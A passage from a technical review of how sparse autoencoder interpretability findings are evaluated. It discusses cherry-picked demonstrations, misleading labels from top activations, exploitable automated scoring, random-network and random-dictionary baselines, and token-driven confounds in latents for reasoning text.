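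On the day the paper came out, Stephen Casper (2024) criticized it in *EIS XIII* for focusing on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". A streetlight demo shows a method on a problem chosen because the method works there, like looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better.

Casper had published ten predictions for the paper about two weeks earlier, and judged that it had met three. In Casper's view, the paper had shown that SAEs could in principle do a useful task, but had not shown that they could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods. Casper wanted an experiment that started from a fixed list of changes to a model's behaviour and compared SAEs with those methods.

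Casper also objected to general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This is true if a dictionary contains some interpretable latents, but a reader could easily take it to mean that most are.

Some commenters thought Casper's criticism was too harsh. One argued that it was important to learn whether the method works on large models, and another that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. Templeton and colleagues had also written that their work doesn't show that any latents are useful for safety. Casper's description fits their steering demonstrations and safety-related latents, but not their comparison of random latents with neurons or their count of London boroughs.

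Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, defend case studies more directly. They study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a relative of the SAE that has 30 million latents, and trace how these latents influence one another, one prompt at a time. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

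In one case, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The traced latents suggested that the model first identifies the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects of such interventions. They also tried to choose their case studies before running these validation experiments. This order strengthens the evidence for each case, because the successes could have been a product of selection if the researchers had run many interventions and kept the cases that worked. The cases are still a biased sample of what the model does.

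Reporting a success rate helps, although what counts as "satisfying insight" is a matter of judgement. A success rate can also be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned rhyming words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the relevant latents.

### Repeating the demonstrations on an open model

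Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with the openly available model Llama 3.1 8B and 32 public dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each. They succeeded with a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. Steering with this latent changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

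But steering depended heavily on the settings. It worked best in the middle layers, while in early layers it tended to produce chaotic text and in late layers it had little effect. Ronge and colleagues also varied the strength between examples, using a coefficient of 2 for coffee, 10 for sadness and 15 for hypothetical phrases such as "would have". If a demonstration includes only the successful setting, readers can't tell how many others failed.

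Some latents didn't match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it, the model replaced "coffin" with words such as "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. This effect fit the latent's activations, but the label was wrong because the latent responds to the letters "coff". Another latent, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on a camera's exposure setting.

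Ronge and colleagues chose these examples too, and say that they lacked the resources for a representative survey. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use the method where safety is critical. Their examples disprove any claim that labels and steering always work, but don't show how often either fails. Anthropic's dictionaries are much larger and might separate meanings that a small dictionary combines.

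### Labels based on the strongest activations

Labelling a latent from the texts that activate it most can be misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this with individual neurons of the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and probably chosen the wrong label.

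Neuron 221 was not unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron when they examined 25 randomly chosen neurons across four datasets. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activation space, or sentences drawn at random. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those drawn at random.

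The geometry of BERT's embedding space explains the illusion. Every dataset has ten sentences that activate a given neuron most, even if the neuron is unrelated to what they have in common. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the shared topic differs between datasets.

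The annotators added to the problem. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Some neurons were consistently associated with a word. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

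SAE latents may be less prone to this illusion because they are inactive on most text. A latent for song lyrics might not activate anywhere in a set of legal documents, whereas a BERT neuron always has ten highest-activating examples. But the strongest activations are a small and unusual part of what a latent responds to. If a latent is active on one token in 100,000, a billion tokens contain 10,000 activations, and the top 20 are 0.2% of them.

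In 2024, the research group EleutherAI tested how the choice of examples affects labels of SAE latents. Labels based only on the strongest activations were too narrow, and predicted a latent's activity less well than labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

### How automated scores work

EleutherAI also developed two ways to score labels automatically, *detection* and *fuzzing*, in which a language model uses the label to answer simple questions.

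Detection tests whether the label can identify texts that activate the latent:

1. Sort the latent's activating texts into ten groups by strength, and take five from each group.
2. Add 20 random texts on which the latent is inactive.
3. Show the language model the label and a random mix of five texts at a time.
4. Ask which of the five activate the latent.

Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right words within a text. The researcher takes seven activating texts from each group, marks the active tokens in five of them, and marks other tokens in the remaining two. The language model must then pick out the correctly marked texts.

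A common way to summarize the answers is *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positives accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and so does always answering "yes", even if most of the examples are positive.

A label can get a high detection score even if it is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" fits every activating text, but it would wrongly predict activation on a text such as "the bus stop". If one random text in 200 contains "stop", a test with 20 random texts has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the wrong label would usually get a near-perfect score. The test would catch this mistake more often with harder negatives, such as texts that activate similar latents.

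Fuzzing is meant to be more demanding, but in EleutherAI's tests the language model was very poor at recognizing incorrect marks. When EleutherAI asked a language model to write new texts that fit a label, the texts for many labels didn't activate the corresponding latent.

### High scores without reading the label

The way a scoring test is built can also reveal its answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, investigated this using fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. The negatives in these tests are inactive texts. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks with a published version of the scoring code.

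In an activating text, the code marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum in that text. In an inactive text, it marks randomly chosen tokens. It bases the number of random marks on how many tokens are active in a typical activating text, including those below the 30% threshold. As a result, the inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in the activating texts.

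Chen wrote a rule that rejects a text if it has exactly as many marks as the code gives to inactive texts, and accepts it otherwise. The rule doesn't use the label or the content of the text. On 1,001 scoring runs for 500 random GPT-2 latents, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

Chen gave the rule the number of marks to look for, which a language model wouldn't have. Another version used only the marks in each run and accepted every text with fewer marks than the highest count. On 500 new latents, this version scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. In a smaller test with 27 runs for a Gemma model, the difference was too uncertain to tell which did better.

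The best possible score for a rule that sees only the marks depends on how different the two kinds of text are. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks on activating and inactive texts, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With identical distributions, no such rule can beat chance.

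A score of 0.838 on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a label is good. But the language models don't seem to have counted the marks. They accepted activating texts about equally often whether or not the number of marks matched that of the inactive texts. Chen also rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of text had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while that of one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001.

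The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different clue, which is whether the text's middle token was marked. Most activating texts are centred on the strongest activation, so their middle token usually is marked. When it wasn't, Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept the activating text. These texts may have been harder to judge, although Llama's acceptance rate showed no clear difference on them.

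Many papers use these scores to rank latents or dictionaries, and Chen says the results do not show that published rankings are wrong. A test with 49 latents found no clear evidence that such clues change the rankings. The test may have been too weak to detect a change, because it also detected no change in 200 trials in which Chen added a clue to half the latents.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label and loses that advantage when the scorer gets another latent's label. One commercial model came close to meeting this standard when Chen removed the position clue. Its predicted activations correlated with the real ones at an average of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. Even a score that passes this test doesn't show that the latent reflects something the underlying model learned, since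 SAEs trained on random networks can also score well.

### One label for many latents

An accurate label may still fail to identify a latent, because it can also fit many others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled latents from two models. These latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents.

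McCann calculates how much uncertainty remains after someone reads a label. If $n_a$ of the $N$ latents have label $a$, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

For these latents, the uncertainty about which latent a label refers to is 2.85 bits, the same as choosing among about seven equally likely latents ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$). Without any label, it would be 9.5 bits.

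Some of this overlap is harmless. The "plural nouns" latents come from different layers and parts of two models, and each of these may represent the same concept. Other latents with the same label differ in ways it leaves out. According to the researchers' notes, some are active in algebra and others in scientific writing. Many of the 722 labels concern singular and plural words, so the overlap in a whole dictionary could be lower. McCann expects automated labels to overlap at least as much as these, but has not measured it.

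Detection scores can't reveal this problem, because "plural nouns" can describe all 101 latents well. McCann proposes a test that compares each latent with similar ones. A language model sees one text that activates only the latent in question and another that activates only its neighbour, and uses the label to decide which is which. If the label fits both latents equally well, the model will be right about half the time. This takes roughly 32 times as many questions as a single detection score, and McCann hasn't yet tried it.

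Shared labels also make it easy to hide a search. Suppose 20 latents have the label "deception", and a researcher tests each one by steering, with a 5% false-positive rate. Even if none has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one seems to work, and the researcher could then report only one "deception latent" and one successful test.

### What to report alongside the examples

Unlike hand-picked examples, a random sample of latents can be used to estimate how common accurate labels are in the whole dictionary. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen latents have accurate labels, the share in the dictionary is probably between about 60% and 78%. This range is practically the same whether the dictionary has one million latents or 34 million.

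Random samples don't help much with rare kinds of latent. If 50 latents in a million are related to deception, a random sample of 100 has only a 0.5% chance of including any. For these, it is more useful to choose a list of concepts in advance and report how many have a corresponding latent, as Templeton and colleagues did with London boroughs.

Researchers should also show examples from the whole range of activations, because showing only the strongest makes latents look clearer than they are. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, tested this without using labels. They looked at five texts at a time, four of which activated the same latent, and tried to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 105 latents, they were right 64% of the time on average, but 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest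 tenth of activations.

Templeton and colleagues argue that weak activations matter less, because the strongest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is a good reason to study strong activations when explaining what a model does. Weak activations matter more if someone uses a latent to detect a behaviour, because a detector that ignored them could miss relevant texts. For example, one commenter on Casper's post found texts clearly about dangerous AI among the weakest activations of a latent for that topic, though the commenter admitted to cherry-picking the example.

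A paper should report how many latents the researchers considered at each stage. Suppose they read the labels of 100 latents and chose 12 to test by steering, and three passed a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If none of the 12 had any effect, three or more would pass only about 2% of the time. But if the researchers had tested all 100, three passes would be fewer than the five expected by chance.

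## Comparing findings with random networks and random dictionaries

A latent can pass a correction for multiple comparisons and a test on new prompts without reflecting anything the model has learned. Both methods test the null hypothesis that the latent has no association with the behaviour. That hypothesis can be false even in a network with random weights, because the network's activations still depend on the text. A stricter test runs the same search on a *computational null*, a system built to lack the mechanism the researcher claims to have found, and compares the results with the original finding.

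### Why random networks carry information about text

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Even if the embeddings are random, "awful" gets the same embedding every time it appears, and the random layers that follow preserve much of this regularity. A latent that responds to "awful" will therefore correlate with negative film reviews in any sample, including new ones, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment or even English.

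*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures how large this effect is. For each layer of the language model BERT, it trains a classifier to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations, then repeats this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers but was not significant in any layer. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

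A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Activations after the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contain. If the trained model had been compared only with guessing, all of its predictive accuracy would have been attributed to the layers, including the part that came from the embeddings.

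### How to run the comparison

Applied to a search for latents, the test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes has these steps:

1. Search the trained model's dictionary and record the best score, $T$.
2. Build a system that lacks the claimed mechanism but is otherwise as similar as possible, such as the same network with random weights.
3. Train a new SAE on that system, run the identical search with the same prompts and search statistic, and record the best score.
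4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random weights, $B$ times in all, to get the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
5. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Each run searches a whole dictionary, so the test accounts for the number of latents, as shuffling the labels does. The researcher can also compare how many latents pass a threshold. If 200 pass in the trained model and an average of 150 pass in the random networks, most of that count could arise without any learning.

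Training the extra SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre GPU, so 19 of them would take more than nine days. Some other nulls need at most one extra run of the model on the prompts. The table lists the main options.

| Comparison system | Question |
|---|---|
| Trained model, shuffled behaviour labels | Is the association more than luck in the sample of prompts? |
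| All weights random | Does the finding depend on anything the model learned? |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | Does it depend on more than the embeddings? |
| One block of layers re-initialised | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does it depend on particular directions in the activation space? |
| Partly trained model | Was it already present at that stage of training? |
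| Dictionary with random directions | Does it depend on the directions the SAE learned? |
| Dictionary with random activation patterns | Does it depend on the SAE having learned when each latent should activate? |

The latent for "wait" that separates step-by-step solutions from direct answers would easily outperform the best latent from a search with shuffled labels. But an SAE trained on a random network could also have a latent for "wait" that separates the two sets about equally well. If it did, that would show that the separation doesn't require learned reasoning.

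A null that differs from the real system in irrelevant ways can be too easy to beat. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an SAE to a model of patients' disease histories, uses random directions as one of its baselines. The SAE averaged 18.3 active latents per token and layer, compared with 14.0 for the random directions, so sparsity could explain part of any difference in their results.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

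In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

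Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. They scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model uses the label to recognize correctly marked texts. The scores for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to the control, which was near chance. Scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and were further apart for the smallest models.

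A latent in a random network can get a high score because its label only has to predict its activation. If the latent is active only on the word "serendipitous", the label "the word 'serendipitous'" can be perfectly accurate even if the network has learned nothing.

The latents did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In the random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens at every layer. In the trained networks, they responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues treat this range as only a rough indicator of abstractness, but it shows that latents with similar label scores can still differ.

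Two earlier studies found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues reported that label scores separated trained from random networks well in a one-layer model. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are already sparse. A given word is absent from most texts, whereas a useful chess concept may apply to many positions. Random networks may preserve the sparsity of the text, or they may add more. Heap and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with toy models but don't determine which is responsible.

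### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They first checked whether ordinary SAEs find the right directions when those directions are known. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as concepts do in text.

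Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in these data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, which fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that rarer concepts were less likely to have their own latent. The synthetic directions occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

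Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with three kinds of restriction:

- *Fixed directions*: each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- *Nearly fixed directions*: each direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- *Fixed encoder*: random weights determine which texts activate each latent most, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the directions.

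They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, then measures its accuracy on new texts. The editing test transfers latent activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

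The table shows the average results over three seeds for one SAE design.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly fixed directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing and editing figures in the main comparison come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models, several layers and two SAE designs. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the dictionaries are equally good.

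Training can still change the nearly fixed directions considerably. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. With completely fixed directions, it was about 0.56. The high editing score seems to depend partly on directions that the SAE learned.

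For a search that ranks latents by activation, the fixed encoder is the most relevant baseline because it randomizes the activation patterns. Only about 30% of its latents had a label accuracy above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The fixed encoder's best latent still reached 0.64 on probing, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of tens of thousands of random patterns will happen to match a concept. Testing on new prompts doesn't rule out this kind of chance match, because a random pattern that really separates two kinds of text will also separate new examples of them.

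Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Fully random dictionaries and more sensitive measures

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested an untrained dictionary with a random encoder and random directions. A single threshold gave it the same average number of active latents as a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Chanin also made a copy of the public SAE with the same encoder but with the directions shuffled among the latents. The table shows results for three of the six benchmarks.

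| Benchmark | Public SAE | Shuffled directions | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, best five latents, 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Label accuracy | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The fully random dictionary scored lower than the public SAE on all six benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines came closer to trained SAEs, probably because the trained half of the SAE could adapt to the random half. But a probing score of 0.745 is high for a dictionary that has learned nothing, and Chanin warns that a reader might mistake such a dictionary for a weak but meaningful SAE. Researchers should report how far a score is above the random dictionary's, as well as above 0.5.

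Shuffling the directions had no effect on probing or label accuracy because both measures use only the latents' activations. Good scores on them are therefore no evidence that an SAE has found meaningful directions. For the same reason, the similar scores of dictionaries with learned and random directions in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments don't show that learned directions are no better than random ones.

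Checking whether latents reappear across seeds can help distinguish trained from random networks when label scores do not. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their comparison of seeds on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents reappeared with nearly every seed, unlike in the trained model, but the random copy's latents could still get high label scores.

Similarity between dictionaries from different seeds needs a random baseline too, because any direction will have a fairly close match in a large enough random dictionary. Liu calculated this baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* for SAEs trained on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity continued to rise for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73,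 or 2.44 times the random value. If training stops once reconstruction looks good, the dictionary may therefore depend mostly on the seed.

### What a match with a random baseline implies

Similar average label scores in trained and random networks don't show that any particular latent is spurious. Ronge and colleagues' coffee latent responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. In a network with random embeddings, the embeddings of these words are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect one latent to respond to all three. A researcher could test this by searching random networks for a latent that responds to translations of the same word.

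Heap and colleagues note that an SAE trained on a random network may faithfully capture the simple computation that the network performs, which includes preserving the structure of its input. A latent can therefore respond to negative words even in a random network, so showing that a model has learned to represent sentiment requires evidence that training made a difference.

A trained model that fails to beat a random network may still have learned something. Individual words reveal much of the sentiment of a film review, so a random network may classify reviews well even if the trained model also understands sentences such as "not bad at all". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests adding tasks whose answers a linear classifier can't read directly from the tokens. A random network should do worse on these, which would make the effect of training easier to detect.

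### When several explanations fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result varies with the prompts, seed or settings, or the researcher omitted a correction for multiple comparisons.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, for example because no single latent predicts the behaviour well.
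- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between the measurement and the claim*: for example, a researcher shows that a classifier can predict sentiment from the activations and concludes that the model computes sentiment.

Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and computational nulls can handle much of the mismatch. The uncorrected sentiment correlations in a random BERT involve both problems. The paper considers these the easier part and argues that non-identifiability is the deeper problem.

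Its main example is easy to restate in terms of latents. Suppose latents $A$ and $B$ are both active on every harmful request and on no other, and the model refuses if at least one is active. One researcher proposes that $A$ alone explains refusal, and tests this by switching off $B$. The model still refuses exactly the harmful requests, so the explanation fits perfectly. Another researcher gets the same result for $B$ alone, and a third for $A$ and $B$ together. Testing more prompts can't decide between the three explanations, because none of them makes any errors. A preference for simplicity rules out the third, which is correct, and leaves the other two tied.

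A different experiment can distinguish between the explanations. Switching on $A$ during a harmless request makes the model refuse, which rules out the explanation based on $B$ alone. Switching on $B$ instead rules out the explanation based on $A$ alone. This example is small enough to show which interventions are needed. In a large network, which components can substitute for one another may depend on the prompt, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the explanations.

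The number of possible explanations grows much faster than the number of latents. A dictionary of a million latents contains about $3 \times 10^{53}$ different sets of ten, and many of these could predict a behaviour almost equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence about equally well, rather than only the one the method returned. A complete list is impractical for a large dictionary, but a researcher can repeat the search without the selected latents and report whether another set predicts the behaviour equally well.

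The paper argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and limits on a classifier's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will fix the failures without a general statistical framework. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them, so an open-ended search can do without computational nulls as long as the researcher presents the resulting latents only as candidates.

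## Latents that track something other than the behaviour

Chance matches and confounded latents look alike in a ranked list, but they diverge as the researcher collects more text.

Suppose a researcher compares reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem step by step, with direct answers. The word "wait" appears in 60% of the traces and 5% of the answers, and one latent is active exactly when the word appears. The table compares this latent's average z-score with that of a chance match, which is the best of a million null latents on the first 100 texts.

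| Texts of each kind | Latent for "wait" | Chance match from the first 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 26.3 | 1.1 |

A Bonferroni correction for a million latents requires a z-score of about 5.3. With more texts, a latent that matched the behaviour by chance soon looks unremarkable, while the latent for "wait" becomes more significant. Its gap of 55 percentage points is real, so no correction, minimum effect size or held-out test from the same source removes it.

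Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give two texts that separate the word "wait" from backtracking. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word, and "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without backtracking. A latent for backtracking should be active only on the first text, and a latent for "wait" only on the second.

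Some confounds are harder to spot because no single word explains them. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 pieces of reasoning that earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that earned a low one. In an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these texts, a small subset of latents separated the two groups cleanly. These latents could be mistaken for ones that track good reasoning, but the groups also differed in wording and completeness. A simple classifier given only the words reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out texts, and 99% of the high-reward texts had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts.

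Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects completeness, but they have stronger evidence that wording alone can separate the groups. A classifier using only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning block had an AUC of 0.70, with an uncertainty of 0.20. Removing the answer-formatting words barely affected the word-based classifier, so the groups must differ in other ways too. Chance may also have contributed, because the researchers chose the latents and measured the separation on the same texts.

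### Why sparsity can favour a recurring word

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn a latent for "wait" more easily than one for reasoning. They model the activations on a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue that is the same in every reasoning text. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between texts, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions.

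The model gives the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of the $k$ directions and all directions perpendicular. The SAE then picks activations that minimize the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of their sizes. The best solution shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single component, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied part consists of many components with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As $k$ grows, nearly all of them fall below $\lambda/2$ and disappear. The average squared length that survives is at most

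$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, with the varied part spread over 100 directions. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75, while the SAE retains at most 1.4% of the varied part's squared length. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations. If $K$ is 10 and the varied part is spread over 1,000 directions, the SAE recovers at most 17% of the varied part.

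The proof does not require $\mathbf{v}_1$ to stand for a word. If a language model represented backtracking with one direction, however the backtracking was phrased, the same calculation would preserve that direction. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE favours whatever is constant across reasoning texts. Whether the constant part is a word or the reasoning itself is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

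### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which combine six language models with different layers, two collections of reasoning text and three search statistics. One collection contains difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other contains general questions with written-out reasoning. The comparison texts come from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They took 1,000 texts of each kind, cut them to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$. In the 14 main configurations, these latents had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference.

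The two collections led to quite different candidates. For the Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 latents. If most candidates tracked reasoning in general, the overlap should have been larger.

The ranking addresses the first of Ma and colleagues' three requirements for a genuine reasoning latent, that it activates much more on reasoning than on other text. To test the second, that it doesn't activate just because a text contains typical reasoning phrases, they used *token injection*:

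1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the latent is most active in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them into ordinary texts, for example three tokens in a text of 64.
3. Compare the latent's activation on 500 texts with the insertions and 500 without, using Cohen's $d$.
4. Repeat this with eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as placing them at the start, spreading them out or including the words that usually precede them.
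5. Classify the latent by the largest effect.

The table shows the thresholds and combined results for the 14 main configurations. Latents that ranked in the top 100 for both collections count twice.

| Class | Cohen's $d$ | p-value | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | 18% |
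| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that inserting a few tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates in the main configurations, counting the first three classes. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to between 43% and 96%. These figures include some small effects. If activations were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a text with insertions activates the latent more than an unmodified text 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The share of candidates with a large effect was 23% to 66% in the main configurations, and only 1% to 8% in the two older Gemma 2 models.

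Taking the largest of eight effects is also a form of selection, which with small samples could turn noise into an apparent effect. But with the 500 texts per group used here, a latent that doesn't respond to insertions has less than a 1% chance of reaching a $d$ of 0.2 in any of the eight tests. Selection matters more for the interpretation, because some of the eight methods insert whole phrases, and a latent that responds to a phrase in context is not a simple word detector. However, in the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues compare the methods, placing single tokens at the start of the text had the largest effect for 70% of the latents.

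The baseline is a larger concern, because the test compares texts with insertions to unmodified ones. Any three stray words at the start of a text may change many latents' activations. A comparison with randomly chosen words, inserted in the same places, would separate the effect of these particular words from that of any disruption.

The size of the response also matters. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, insertions raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. A few latents with very large activations may therefore explain why the averages are so close.

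### Searching for counterexamples

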